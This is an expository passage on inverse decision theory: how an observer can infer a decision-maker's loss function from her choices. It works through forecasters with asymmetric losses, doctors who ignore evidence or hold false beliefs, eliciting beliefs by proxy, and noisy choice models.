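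A forecaster who knows the outcome will therefore report it, however bad each kind of error would be. One who considers underestimates nine times as bad as overestimates will report the same number as one who thinks the reverse. Their forecasts reveal no more about their loss functions than the doctor's decisions did in the hospital with the perfect test.

The two forecasters make different forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the loss is α per unit of underestimation and 1 − α per unit of overestimation. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the loss by α per unit if the outcome is higher, and increases it by 1 − α per unit if the outcome is lower. The expected decrease and increase are equal when the outcome has probability α of falling below the forecast, so the best forecast is the α-quantile of the forecaster's distribution. The table shows the results when the deficit is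 equally likely to take any value in the given range.

| Possible deficit, % of national income | Forecast with α = 0.9 | Forecast with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 3.80 | 2.20 |
| 2.9 to 3.1 | 3.08 | 2.92 |
| exactly 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

An observer can estimate α by counting how often the outcome falls below the forecast. If this happens in 75 years out of 100, α is about 0.75, and the forecaster considers underestimates three times as bad as overestimates. *Estimation and testing of forecast rationality under flexible loss* shows that an observer can recover such parameters without seeing the model behind the forecasts. Recovering the doctor's c required cases near one particular probability, but here every forecast with a continuous spread of possible outcomes depends on α. This method assumes that the loss is proportional to the size of the error.

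### Loss functions that give the same forecasts

Lieli and Stinchcombe drop the assumption of proportional losses and allow any continuous loss function under which a forecaster who is certain of the outcome forecasts that outcome. Quite different loss functions can then lead to the same forecasts in every possible situation. One of their examples has three outcomes, which could be a low, medium or high deficit, and the losses from confusing them are as follows.

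| | Low and medium | Medium and high | Low and high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Forecaster B | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Forecaster A considers confusing medium with high twice as bad as confusing low with medium, while forecaster B considers it only a third as bad. For both, the cost of confusing low with high is the sum of the other two costs, so the costs behave like distances between points on a line. The median minimises the expected distance wherever the points lie, so both forecasters always report the median, and their reports can't distinguish them however much uncertainty they face, and of whatever kind. The doctor's case doesn't have this problem because, with only two outcomes, any two loss functions that lead to the same choice at every probability have the same c.

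Such coincidences are rare. If A's loss from confusing low with high were 3.1 instead of 3, the loss function would no longer be one of the exceptions. Lieli and Stinchcombe's main theorem shows that the exceptions form a vanishingly small part of the whole class, in a sense that extends the idea of a set of measure zero. An observer can recover any other loss function, up to scale, if the forecaster's circumstances vary enough. They vary enough if her probability distributions come arbitrarily close to every possible distribution and the range of outcomes she considers possible varies just as freely.

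Much of this variation is also necessary. When the outcome can be any number in an interval, an observer who wants a guarantee for every non-exceptional loss function needs distributions arbitrarily close to certainty about each outcome. Some forecasters would be so reluctant to predict a particular outcome wrongly that they would predict it only when almost sure of it, so an observer who never saw them almost sure would never see that forecast. Similarly, if a doctor's c is 0.99, an observer needs to see her decisions for patients with risks close to 99%, who are nearly clear cases but borderline for her.

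### Limiting what the forecaster can report

An observer can sometimes learn more by giving the forecaster fewer options. Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, study the Bregman losses, a large family that includes squared error. Forecasters with any of these losses report the mean of their distribution if they can name any number, so their forecasts are identical. But the mean is often not a possible outcome. A forecaster who must name a possible outcome then has to choose a substitute, and different Bregman losses lead to different substitutes. An analyst who must recommend buying, holding or selling a share faces roughly the same restriction.

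For a yes-or-no event, the difference is easy to calculate. One family of Bregman losses has a parameter a, which can be any number except zero. Asked for the probability of the event, every forecaster in the family reports it truthfully. Asked to answer yes or no, she answers yes only if the probability is above

1 / (1 − e^(−a)) − 1/a

This cutoff is 0.66 when a = 2 and 0.34 when a = −2. Two forecasters with these values would both put an event at 50%, but the one with a = 2 would answer no and the one with a = −2 would answer yes. Under such losses, an observer could learn about a only from yes-or-no answers, no matter how many honest risk estimates they collected.

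Limiting the options doesn't help identify losses for which a quantile is the best forecast. A quantile can always be chosen from among the possible outcomes, so the forecaster still reports it. She reports the same α-quantile whether she measures errors in dollars, in squared dollars or on any other increasing scale. Lieli and colleagues prove that losses of this kind are always among the exceptions, so no forecasts can reveal the scale.

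*Estimation and testing of forecast rationality under flexible loss* concluded from its estimates of α that International Monetary Fund forecasts for some countries treated underpredicted budget deficits as up to three times as bad as overpredicted ones, but this interpretation depends on loss being proportional to the error. Lieli and colleagues re-estimated α for the French forecasts of 1980 to 2000 under five different scales. Their estimates ranged from 0.33 to 0.46, each with a standard error of 0.11, and none differed significantly from 0.5 at the 5% level. Even a value of exactly 0.5 would show only that the forecaster reported the median, which can be the best forecast whether she considers the two kinds of error equally bad or considers either one worse.

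Lieli and colleagues call the 2013 result a "possibility theorem" and doubt that real forecasting records contain enough variation for anyone to apply it directly. An economist using such records has to justify the shape of the loss function on other grounds, for instance by arguing that only the size of the error matters in that setting.

The assumed shape of the loss function also determines whether a forecaster appears rational. Economists have often found that survey forecasts are biased and concluded that the forecasters were irrational. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show that if the loss function is even slightly asymmetric, the standard tests do little to distinguish an irrational forecaster from a rational one who considers one kind of error worse than the other.

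## Decision-makers with systematic mistakes or wrong beliefs

The doctor in the basic model uses everything in the record, knows exactly what it implies about each patient's risk, and follows the best possible decision rule. Real doctors may overlook evidence or misjudge it. If they do so in the same way with every patient, a longer record won't average the mistakes out. An observer can often still recover c if they know what form the mistakes take, but generally can't if they assume nothing about that form, because an unusual loss function and an unusual mistake can lead to the same decisions.

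### A doctor who ignores some of the evidence

Laidlaw and Russell model a mistaken decision-maker as someone who picks the decision rule with the lowest expected loss for her c, but only from a restricted set H, which may not contain the best rule overall. For example, a doctor in a hectic emergency room might go by blood pressure and heart rate alone. H is then the set of all rules that use only those two readings.

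In an invented example, the two signs that matter are an abnormal ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and pain that spreads to the arm. Each sign occurs in half the patients, independently of the other, so each row below describes a quarter of them. The doctor has c = 0.6 and ignores arm pain.

| ECG | Arm pain | Risk given both signs | Risk given the ECG alone | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
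| normal | no | 10% | 20% | withhold |
| normal | yes | 30% | 20% | withhold |
| abnormal | no | 50% | 70% | treat |
| abnormal | yes | 90% | 70% | treat |

An observer who assumes that she uses both signs compares her decisions with the third column. She withholds treatment at 30% and treats at 50%, so the observer concludes that c is above 0.3 and at most 0.5. Her actual c is outside this interval. The observer believes that she considers a missed heart attack at least as bad as a needless treatment, but she considers the needless treatment 1.5 times as bad. The observer cannot detect the error from the record, because a single threshold fits every decision.

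An observer who knows that she ignores arm pain will use the fourth column instead and conclude that c is above 0.2 and at most 0.7. This interval is wider, but it contains the true value.

The error matters most to someone who wants to improve her decisions. She should, by her own standards, treat only patients with both signs, since 50% is below 0.6. That rule would cut her average loss per patient from 0.13 to 0.105. The observer who put c between 0.3 and 0.5 would tell her that her present rule is already the best.

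An observer can sometimes tell from the record that something is wrong. Suppose a doctor ignores the ECG and puts the risk at 60% for patients with arm pain and 30% for those without. If her c is 0.5, she treats everyone with arm pain and nobody else. Judged by both signs, she treats patients with arm pain and a normal ECG, whose risk is 30%, but not patients with an abnormal ECG and no arm pain, whose risk is 50%. No single c fits both choices. Ignoring arm pain instead creates no such conflict, because every treated patient happens to be at higher risk than every untreated one.

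Economists face the same problem when they study who goes to college. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) describes three well-known analyses that each made a different assumption about how young people use what they know about their own ability when they predict their earnings. If young people don't take their ability into account but the researcher assumes they do, the researcher may conclude from their choices that they don't care about earnings at all.

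### When the observer knows the restriction

In the ECG example, the observer corrected the inference by replacing each patient's risk with the risk given the evidence the doctor used. Laidlaw and Russell extend this to many other kinds of restricted set.

A set of rules is monotone if, for any two rules in it, one treats every patient the other treats. Only the rules that are best in H for some value of c need to satisfy this condition. When they do, the doctor drops patients from treatment as c rises but never adds any.

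Rules that apply a cutoff to a single score are monotone. The best rules based on a given list of signs are also monotone, because each applies a cutoff to the risk given those signs. A hospital that allowed only two protocols, "treat everyone over 60" and "treat everyone with an abnormal ECG", could break the condition. If each protocol were better for some values of c, a doctor whose c changed might start treating a 50-year-old with an abnormal ECG and stop treating a 70-year-old with a normal one.

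When the condition holds, each patient has one value of c at which the best available rule switches from treating that patient to not treating them. Laidlaw and Russell call this value the induced posterior probability, q_H(x). If h_c is the best rule in H for loss parameter c, then

q_H(x) = sup {c : h_c(x) = 1} = inf {c : h_c(x) = 0}

so q_H(x) is both the upper limit of the values at which she would treat and the lower limit of the values at which she wouldn't. (It is 0 for a patient whom no available rule would treat, and 1 for one whom every rule would.) The doctor treats every patient with q_H(x) above c and no patient with q_H(x) below it. If H contains all possible rules, q_H is the ordinary posterior probability q. If H contains only rules based on the ECG, q_H is 0.2 for a normal ECG and 0.7 for an abnormal one.

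The observer now has the same problem as in the basic model, with q_H in place of q. Theorem 4.7 therefore gives the same number of decisions, log(2/δ) / (p_c ε), as Theorem 4.2, except that p_c is now the density of the induced risks on each side of c. If a doctor neglects some evidence, her c needn't be harder to find, as long as the observer knows what she neglects.

The induced risks may have a very different density from q. The ECG produces only two induced risks, so observing more patients will never narrow the interval between 0.2 and 0.7. The observer can also benefit when a decision-maker ignores evidence. Suppose a hospital has a perfect test for heart attacks, but one doctor never looks at the result and relies on blood pressure instead. Every patient is a clear case to anyone who reads the whole record, but not to her, so her decisions can reveal her c. Corollary 4.12, which states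 that clear cases reveal nothing, doesn't rule this out because it guarantees failure only for some set of rules, such as the unrestricted set, and not for every set.

Laidlaw and Russell argue that when the correct decision is certain, a decision-maker can generally go wrong only by making random slips or by getting every case wrong, and that neither is a realistic description of a doctor. The doctor who ignores the perfect test is a counterexample to the first claim, because she treats some obvious heart attacks and misses others depending on the patient's blood pressure.

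### When the observer doesn't know the restriction

An observer often suspects that a doctor ignores some signs but doesn't know which ones. Laidlaw and Russell represent this with a family of rule sets, any of which might be the one the doctor chooses from. One family has a set for every possible selection of signs. Another has a set for every way of weighting the signs to make a score, which covers a doctor who gives some signs too much or too little weight but then sets her cutoff well.

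The observer looks for every combination of a rule set in the family and a value of c that reproduces all the decisions. In the ECG example, a doctor who uses both signs fits the record if her c is between 0.3 and 0.5, and one who ignores arm pain fits it if her c is between 0.2 and 0.7. The observer can therefore conclude only that c is between 0.2 and 0.7.

With more varied patients, one might expect a long record to settle both questions. Lemma D.3 describes a case in which it never does. Patients take two tests, A and B, with scores a and b between −1 and 1. In half the patients both scores are negative, and in the other half both are positive. Within each half, the scores are spread evenly and independently. The risk of a heart attack is

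- 2/3 + (2/15)a + (8/15)b if both scores are negative
- 1/3 + (8/15)a + (2/15)b if both are positive

A doctor who reads only test A has to average over the possible scores on test B. For her, the risk rises with a and passes 2/5 at a = 0, so if her c is 2/5, she treats everyone with a positive score. For a doctor who reads only test B, the risk passes 3/5 at b = 0, so if her c is 3/5, she also treats everyone with a positive score. The two scores always have the same sign, so these doctors treat the same patients. Nobody could use any record to tell which doctor is which, even though the first considers a missed heart attack 1.5 times as bad as a needless treatment and the second holds the reverse.

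An observer could at least tell that neither doctor uses both tests, because patients who score just below zero have a true risk of about 2/3 and go untreated, while those just above zero have a true risk of about 1/3 and receive treatment. To find a doctor's c, the observer would then only need to learn which test she reads.

### Minimum disagreement and the cost of not knowing

Theorem 4.10 gives a condition that excludes such coincidences. It uses a quantity called minimum disagreement. For a rule h and a rival set of rules H̃,

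MD(h, H̃) = inf over h̃ in H̃ of P(h̃(X) ≠ h(X))

This is the share of patients for whom the closest rule in the rival set differs from h. It is zero for the doctors with tests A and B, because each one's rule can reproduce the other's decisions exactly.

Let h_c be the doctor's actual rule and h_c' the rule she would choose from the same set if her loss parameter were c'. Let opt(H̃) be the rules in H̃ that are the best in that set for some loss parameter. Her rule and the family are α-MD-smooth if all the sets have monotone optimal rules and, for every rival set and every c' between 0 and 1,

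MD(h_c', opt(H̃)) ≤ (1 + α|c' − c|) · MD(h_c, opt(H̃))

Suppose a rival set can imitate the doctor's actual rule for all but 2% of patients, and α is 5. If her c moved by 0.1, the rival set would have to imitate her new rule for all but 3%. If a rival set imitates her perfectly at her actual c, the right-hand side is zero, so it must also do so at every other c. The doctor with test A fails this requirement because cutoffs on test B can imitate her perfectly only when c is 0.40. If her c were 0.41, she would leave patients untreated whose A score was between 0 and about 0.019, and no cutoff on test B could reproduce that.

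If the condition holds and there are enough patients with induced risks near c on both sides, Theorem 4.10 guarantees precision ε with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of decisions of the order of

(α/ε + 1/ε²) · (d + log(1/δ)) / p_c

leaving out some logarithmic factors. Here d measures how varied the rules in the family are. It is an upper bound on the VC dimension, the largest number of patients for whom the rules can between them produce every possible combination of decisions. For cutoffs on one score the VC dimension is 1, because no cutoff can treat a patient with a score of 3 while leaving one with a score of 5 untreated.

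The important change from Theorem 4.7 is that 1/ε has become 1/ε². The square comes from how closely two groups of patients must match. The first is the doctor's marginal group, the patients she would stop treating if her c rose by ε/2. The share of them having a heart attack must lie between c and c + ε/2. A rival explanation that fits the whole record with an estimate ĉ greater than c has its own marginal group, and at least a share ĉ of those patients are having a heart attack. If the two groups consist of nearly the same patients, these shares must be close, and so ĉ must be close to c. The doctor's marginal group contains roughly a share p_c ε of all patients. For the shares to agree to within ε, the groups can differ by only a fraction ε of that, which is p_c ε² of all patients. Getting a rule right to that accuracy takes a number of decisions proportional to 1/(p_c ε²). The smoothness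 condition lets the observer go from agreement at the doctor's actual c to agreement about who is on the margin.

When the observer doesn't know which signs she uses, the length of the record matters more than the number of signs in it. If she uses s signs out of n, Laidlaw and Russell show that d can be replaced by a term proportional to s·log n, if the observer chooses the smallest set of signs that fits. Going from 10 recorded signs to 1,000 only triples this term. Smoothness holds in this case if her patients' risks aren't too tightly bunched and every other set of signs either gives exactly the same risks as hers or leads to rules that differ from hers on at least a fixed share of patients.

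Theorem D.1 shows that the 1/ε² is unavoidable, using two doctors. One has c = 1/2 and decides by a score. The other has a c at least 2ε higher and lowers the score slightly whenever the patient has a certain symptom. They disagree only about patients who have the symptom and a score in a narrow range, who make up a share 20p_c ε² of all patients. Until one of these patients arrives, the observer can't tell which doctor made the record. The table compares the resulting minimum number of decisions with the minimum from Theorem 4.11, where the observer knows the rule set, using p_c = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 for both.

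| Precision ε | Minimum if the observer knows the rule set | Minimum if the observer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 58 |
| 0.05 | 58 | 231 |
| 0.025 | 116 | 922 |
| 0.0125 | 231 | 3,685 |

The patients these doctors treat differently are all clear cases. Each is certainly having a heart attack, and the doctor with the higher c leaves them untreated only because she misreads the symptom. In the basic model, an observer learns nothing from such patients. But if doctors can make systematic mistakes, a clear case can show which rule a doctor follows, and the observer needs to know that rule before the doctor's other decisions can reveal c.

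Theorem D.2 concerns the variety of possible rules. It describes a hospital with many types of patient, where the doctor may err in either direction on each type and the value of c that fits her decisions depends on the balance of these errors. If the number of decisions is at most on the order of √d/(p_c ε), any method has at least a 1 in 160 chance of missing c by ε or more. (The paper's introduction to the theorem has ε² here, but the theorem and its proof have ε.) Theorem 4.10 requires a number of decisions proportional to d, not √d, so a gap remains between the two results. Laidlaw and Russell left the exact requirement as an open problem in 2021.

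### Why "close to optimal" is too weak an assumption

An observer who doesn't know what form a doctor's mistakes take might assume only that they are small, meaning that her expected loss is within some tolerance Δ of the lowest possible. Lemma C.1 shows that c can be impossible to recover under this assumption, even though it sounds more cautious than assuming a particular restricted set.

The proof reuses the hospital and the two doctors from Theorem 4.11, whose loss parameters are 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε, but gives the uncertain band a density of Δ. Both doctors treat patients whose risk is above 1/2 − ε. This rule is optimal for the doctor with the lower c. The other doctor treats some patients she shouldn't, but they make up only 2εΔ of the total, and each mistake adds little expected loss because the patient's risk is so close to her threshold. Her average loss is 2ε²Δ above the minimum,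 well within the tolerance. Since the two doctors' records are identical, any method's estimate of c is off by at least ε with probability at least 1/2 for at least one of them. If both doctors had decided optimally, an observer could have found either one's c from the same hospital.

A similar calculation works for hospitals with more borderline patients. If risks near the threshold have density p, a doctor whose cutoff is a distance t from her c adds pt²/2 to her average loss. So a tolerance of Δ allows any cutoff within √(2Δ/p) of c. With p = 1 and Δ = 0.01, this distance is 0.14. An observer who saw a doctor start treating at exactly 50% risk could conclude only that her c was between 0.36 and 0.64, so the doctor might consider a missed heart attack anywhere from 0.56 to 1.8 times as bad as a needless treatment.

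The doctor who ignored arm pain had an average loss 0.025 above the minimum, which is two and a half times this tolerance. The observer could still draw a correct conclusion about her because they knew what kind of mistake she was making. Knowing the form of a large mistake can be more useful for recovering c than knowing only that a mistake is small.

Laidlaw and Russell also consider a decision-maker who minimises a smoother substitute for her true loss because the true loss is hard to optimise. If she can choose any decision rule, reasonable substitutes lead her to the same decisions as the true loss would, so the basic results still apply. But if she must choose from a restricted set of rules, the substitute may lead her to a different rule, and Theorems 4.7 and 4.10 no longer apply.

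### Beliefs that are wrong

The doctor who ignores arm pain has incomplete information, but her beliefs are true. Among patients with an abnormal ECG, 70% really are having a heart attack. A doctor may also have false beliefs.

Suppose a doctor has c = 0.2, so she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as a needless treatment, but she believes the odds of a heart attack are twice what they really are. She treats whenever she thinks the risk is at least 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The true odds are then at least 1 to 8, so she is actually treating whenever the true risk is at least 1/9, or about 11%. An observer who assumes she knows the true risks will infer that c is about 0.11 and that she considers a missed heart attack eight times as bad as a needless treatment.

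A doctor with c = 1/9 and correct beliefs would treat exactly the same patients, as would many others. If a doctor multiplies the true odds by k and switches at a true risk of q*, then

c / (1 − c) = k · q* / (1 − q*)

The observer can find q* to any precision from enough decisions, but every pair of k and c that satisfies this equation fits them equally well. Here are some of the pairs for a doctor who switches at 1/9.

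| What she does to the true odds | Her c | How bad she considers a missed heart attack, compared with a needless treatment |
|---|---|---|
| halves them | 0.06 | 16 times as bad |
| gets them right | 0.11 | 8 times as bad |
| doubles them | 0.20 | 4 times as bad |
| multiplies them by 4 | 0.33 | twice as bad |
| multiplies them by 8 | 0.50 | equally bad |

No particular pattern of patients would help, because more borderline patients only make the estimate of q* more precise.

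The problem is older than inverse decision theory and applies to every choice made by maximising expected utility. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) describes it in general form. A person values an option by multiplying its utility in each possible state of the world by that state's probability, then adding the products. If her probabilities are all above zero, an observer can replace them with any others above zero and rescale the utilities in each state so that the products stay the same. The new beliefs and utilities then explain all her choices as well as the real ones do. Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, conceded in a letter to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he could live with it until somebody found a better approach.

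The traditional solution is to assume that utility doesn't depend on the state, so that a hundred dollars, for example, is worth the same to a person whatever happens. An observer can then recover the person's beliefs. But an observer who wants to learn c can't make this assumption, because c compares how much a mistake matters when the patient is healthy with how much it matters when she is having a heart attack. Assuming that mistakes matter equally in both states would fix c at 0.5 before the observer had seen any decisions.

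Manski illustrates the confusion with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of a sum of money and both get nothing if the offer is refused. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists took this as evidence that people value fairness. Manski considers selfish proposers, who care only about their own payoff, and fair-minded ones, who maximise the product of the two payoffs. Either kind may hold any of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. With $10 to divide, they make these offers.

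| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|
| rises from 50% at $0 to 100% at $5 | $2.50 | $5 |
| rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $5 | $5 | $5 |
| rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $10 | $5 | $6.67 |

Four of the six types offer half, and two of those four are selfish. An observer who sees an offer of half can't tell whether the proposer values fairness or fears a refusal.

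Economists usually assume that people's beliefs are correct, so that only their preferences are left to infer. Manski finds this assumption implausible in general. People trying to predict what schooling will earn them lack the same data as the economists who study the question, and those economists disagree.

### When the confusion matters

An observer who only wants to predict the doctor's decisions about similar patients can ignore the problem, because assuming a c of 0.11 and correct beliefs gives the right predictions. Those predictions may fail once her beliefs change. Suppose the hospital gives her a computer display of each patient's true risk, and she trusts it. She will still treat patients with a risk of at least 11% if her c is 0.11, but only those with a risk of at least 20% if her c is 0.2 and she had been doubling the odds.

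False beliefs can also distort comparisons between groups. Laidlaw and Russell propose estimating c separately for patients with and without insurance, and suggest that an observer might regard a difference as a sign of discrimination. Suppose a doctor has c = 0.2 for everyone and judges insured patients' risks correctly, but believes uninsured patients' odds are half their true value. She treats insured patients when their actual risk is at least 20%, but uninsured patients only when it is at least 33%. She appears to consider a missed heart attack four times as bad as a needless treatment for an insured patient, but only twice as bad for an uninsured one. Her uninsured patients do get worse care, but this is because she underestimates their risks, which better information might correct. If she considered their heart attacks less important, information about risk would make no difference.

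### Distorted weighting of probabilities

A doctor may know the true risk but give it too much or too little weight. In prospect theory, a model of choice from behavioural economics, people weight outcomes by distorted probabilities, typically overweighting small ones and underweighting large ones. Laidlaw and Russell leave prospect theory to future work.

In a simple version, the doctor weights a heart attack by w(q) instead of q, weights no heart attack by 1 − w(q), and treats when w(q) is at least c. If w doubles the odds, a doctor with c = 0.2 will treat from a true risk of 1/9. The doctor who believed the odds were double does the same, so we can't tell the two apart from their decisions.

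The typical distortion would make people's loss functions look more extreme than they are. A doctor with a low c overweights risks near her threshold, so she begins to treat at a true risk below c, and the observer's estimate of c is too low. A juror with a high c underweights probabilities of guilt near her threshold, so she convicts only at a true probability above c, and the estimate is too high.

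### Information that isn't in the record

The observer may have less information than the doctor. Manski (2018), in *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, points out that clinicians can see many things about a patient that guidelines and risk calculators leave out. A widely used American calculator for breast cancer risk uses eight characteristics, including age and the number of close female relatives (mother, sisters and daughters) with the disease. It omits heavy drinking and breast cancer in more distant relatives, though both may be related to the risk.

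One guideline that uses the calculator recommends annual check-ups for women whose five-year risk of invasive cancer is below 1.7%, and a more aggressive approach, such as a preventive drug, for those above it. Suppose a clinician applies the same threshold to her own risk estimates. The calculator puts one woman at 1.5%, but the clinician puts her at 2.5% because she knows the woman drinks heavily and has several affected aunts. The calculator puts another woman at 2.0%, but the clinician puts her at 1.4% because this woman has neither risk factor. The clinician prescribes the drug to the first woman but not the second. No single threshold on the calculator's risks fits both decisions, so an observer who has only the calculator may think the clinician is careless or inconsistent, when she has applied one threshold to better information.

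Missing information can also shift the estimate of c in one direction. Suppose a hospital's records put the risk for a group of chest-pain patients at 12%. The doctor can see that one in ten of them is grey and sweating. Those patients have a risk of 48% and the rest have a risk of 8%, which averages to 12%. With c = 0.1, she treats only the grey and sweating patients. An observer who infers c from her decisions for most patients at each recorded risk, and attributes the exceptions to random mistakes, will conclude that c is above 0.12.

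Lieli and Stinchcombe's limits for an observer who sees less than the decision-maker avoid this mistake because they use only the share of the group having heart attacks and the share the doctor treats. But when those shares are 12% and 10%, the limits show only that c is at least 0.02. They also assume that the doctor's probabilities are correct, so an observer who doubts both her information and her judgment can't rely on these limits.

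A record that fits no single value of c therefore has several possible explanations. The doctor may be ignoring evidence the observer has, using evidence the observer lacks, misjudging some kinds of patient, or making random errors. The observer needs information besides the decisions to choose among these explanations.

### Asking for beliefs separately

Manski concludes that choices alone aren't enough for studying decisions under uncertainty, and recommends also asking people for their probabilities. Suppose the hospital asks the doctor who doubles the odds to write down each patient's risk before deciding. Her figures are wrong, but she treats all the patients she puts at 20% or more, and only those. The observer can then estimate c as in the basic model, using her probabilities instead of the true risks.

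The same question also works when a doctor ignores evidence or uses evidence that isn't in the records. A doctor who ignores arm pain will write down 20% or 70%. One who notices that a patient is grey and sweating will write down 48%, though the probability based on the hospital's records is 12%. In each case, the doctor's answer is the probability to use in the threshold rule, and the observer doesn't have to know how she arrived at it.

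The answers must be numbers, because if the hospital asks only whether the patient is having a heart attack, choosing "yes" or "no" is itself a decision with its own loss function. Manski notes in his work on patient care that a "yes" from a forecaster who considers both kinds of error equally bad shows only that she puts the probability at one half or more. For the same reason, most research comparing clinicians' predictions with statistical formulas reveals little about the probabilities clinicians have in mind. That research also has not tested how well clinicians judge what patients value.

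Some doctors may not have an exact probability in mind. Manski suggests letting people give a range. If a doctor treats a patient whose probability she puts at 15–25%, and withholds treatment from one she puts at 5–15%, the observer can conclude that c is above 0.05 and at most 0.25, provided she acts on some figure within each range. Ranges are less informative than exact answers, but they don't require her to be more precise than she can be.

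Asking decision-makers for their beliefs doesn't solve the problem of distorted weights. A doctor who knows that a patient's risk is 1/9 but weighs it as 20% will truthfully write down 11%, and the observer will still infer that c is 0.11. To correct for this, the observer would have to measure how she weighs probabilities in other decisions and assume she weighs them the same way at work.

People may also have reasons not to report their beliefs accurately. Economists often reward accurate answers with money, but this works only if money is worth the same to the person whatever happens. Tsakas gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. Money will be worth more to her if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. Suppose she thinks he has a 50% chance of recovery, and money would be worth twice as much to her if he recovered. She will then bet as though his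 chances were two in three, and an observer who ignores her stake in the outcome will wrongly conclude that this is what she believes.

Tsakas solves this by asking about something else, which he calls a proxy. In his example, the husband enters a drug trial in which he is equally likely to get the drug or a placebo. If he recovers, his wife won't care which he got, so she has no reason to distort her bets about it. The same is true if he stays paralysed. The observer can therefore learn how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't.

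Suppose her answers are 60% and 40%. Let μ be her probability that he recovers on the placebo, which is also what she believed before the trial, and ν her probability that he recovers on the drug. By Bayes' rule,

- ν / (ν + μ) = 0.6
- (1 − ν) / ((1 − ν) + (1 − μ)) = 0.4

The only solution is μ = 0.4 and ν = 0.6, so she originally gave him a 40% chance of recovery. The observer learned this without offering her a bet on the recovery itself.

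The method needs a proxy that affects her beliefs. If she thought the drug was useless, she would answer 50% to both questions, and every value of μ would fit. The observer must also assume that she doesn't care which treatment her husband got once his health is known. That would be wrong if the drug had unpleasant side effects. Tsakas argues that such an assumption is usually much easier to defend than the one it replaces, that she doesn't care whether he recovers.

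## Random errors and pairwise comparisons

Each doctor so far would make the same decision if the same patient arrived twice. Real people often choose differently when they face the same options again, as Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out in *Time Will Tell*. The impossibility result for clear cases does not allow for such errors, which can carry information about c if they become rarer as the loss they cause grows.

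### Finding c from mistakes in clear cases

In the logistic choice model, an error becomes less likely as its expected cost rises:

P(treat) = σ(β(q − c)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The difference q − c is the extra expected loss from withholding treatment, and β measures how strongly that difference affects her choice. She treats half the time if β = 0 or q = c. As β grows, her behaviour approaches the threshold rule. With c = 0.1 and β = 40, she treats 12% of patients whose risk is 5% and 88% of those whose risk is 15%.

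Let e₀ be the share of clearly healthy patients she treats and e₁ the share of clear heart attacks she leaves untreated. Setting q to 0 and then to 1 gives

- e₀ = σ(−βc)
- e₁ = σ(−β(1 − c))

The function logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) reverses σ, so logit(e₀) = −βc and logit(e₁) = −β(1 − c). The two add up to −β, and dividing the first by the sum leaves c:

c = logit(e₀) / (logit(e₀) + logit(e₁))

Under this model, clear cases identify c only through the doctor's mistakes. Suppose she treats 2% of clearly healthy patients and misses 0.1% of clear heart attacks. The logits of these rates are −3.89 and −6.91, so c is 3.89/10.80, or 0.36, and she considers a missed heart attack 1.8 times as bad as a needless treatment.

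The same calculation gives β = 10.8, which is harder to interpret. β would be ten times as large if a doctor minded every error ten times as much and her choices were otherwise equally noisy. It would also be ten times as large if she minded errors no more than before but became ten times as sensitive to differences in loss. We therefore can't infer the absolute size of her losses from β.

### The assumed shape of the noise

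The formula for c assumes the logistic curve, but other curves also make errors with larger losses rarer. If the doctor's noise follows a curve F, the formula becomes F⁻¹(e₀) / (F⁻¹(e₀) + F⁻¹(e₁)). Here are the results for the same error rates of 2% and 0.1%.

| Assumed noise | c | A missed heart attack, compared with a needless treatment |
|---|---|---|
| logistic | 0.36 | 1.8 times as bad |
| normal | 0.40 | 1.5 times as bad |
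| Cauchy | 0.05 | 20 times as bad |

The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often. With Cauchy noise, the error rate falls slowly as the difference in loss grows, so an error rate twenty times lower implies a loss about twenty times higher. All three curves fit the record of clear cases perfectly, so the record gives no reason to prefer one of them.

If the observer assumes only that the noise is symmetric and the same for every patient, the two error rates show only whether c is above or below 0.5. The doctor makes fewer errors of the kind she considers worse, so e₀ > e₁ means that c is below 0.5. But for every c between 0 and 0.5, some symmetric distribution produces error rates of exactly 2% and 0.1%.

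Errors in clear cases are also rare. Among 1,000 clear heart attacks, the doctor will miss one on average, and there is a 37% chance that she will miss none. If she misses none, the logistic formula gives c = 0, as if needless treatment didn't matter to her. With 10,000 clear cases of each kind, the standard error of the logistic estimate falls to about 0.01, but the gap of 0.04 between the logistic and normal answers does not shrink.

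Some errors don't depend on how bad the doctor considers each kind of mistake. Suppose a doctor has c = 0.1 and β = 39.4, and once in a thousand patients she ticks the wrong box on the form. Without these slips she would treat 1.9% of healthy patients and miss almost no clear heart attacks. With them, her error rates are 2% and 0.1%, and the logistic formula again gives 0.36. She considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, but the slips make her look as if she considers it less than twice as bad. If all her errors were slips, the formula would give 0.5 whatever her values were.

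Borderline cases avoid most of these difficulties. If the noise is symmetric, the doctor treats half of the patients whose risk equals c, so an observer can find c by looking for the risk at which her treatment rate crosses 50%, without knowing the shape of the curve. Ticking the wrong box once in a thousand times doesn't move that point. Manski's maximum score estimator also relies on this 50% crossing.

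Laidlaw and Russell exclude models of this family from their analysis on the grounds that such models treat decisions as random and can't represent systematic mistakes. The impossibility result still holds in practice, because an observer can avoid it only by assuming the shape of the noise and then inferring the loss function from a handful of mistakes.

### When symmetry fails

Even assuming that the noise is symmetric can be risky. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues restate a result well known to specialists, that an observer cannot infer a preference from choice frequencies without assuming something about the noise. In their example, a person chooses between a safe payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20. Her attitude to risk varies between occasions. Her utility from a sum of money is that sum raised to a power α, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4. She takes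 the lottery when α is above 1, which happens 40% of the time.

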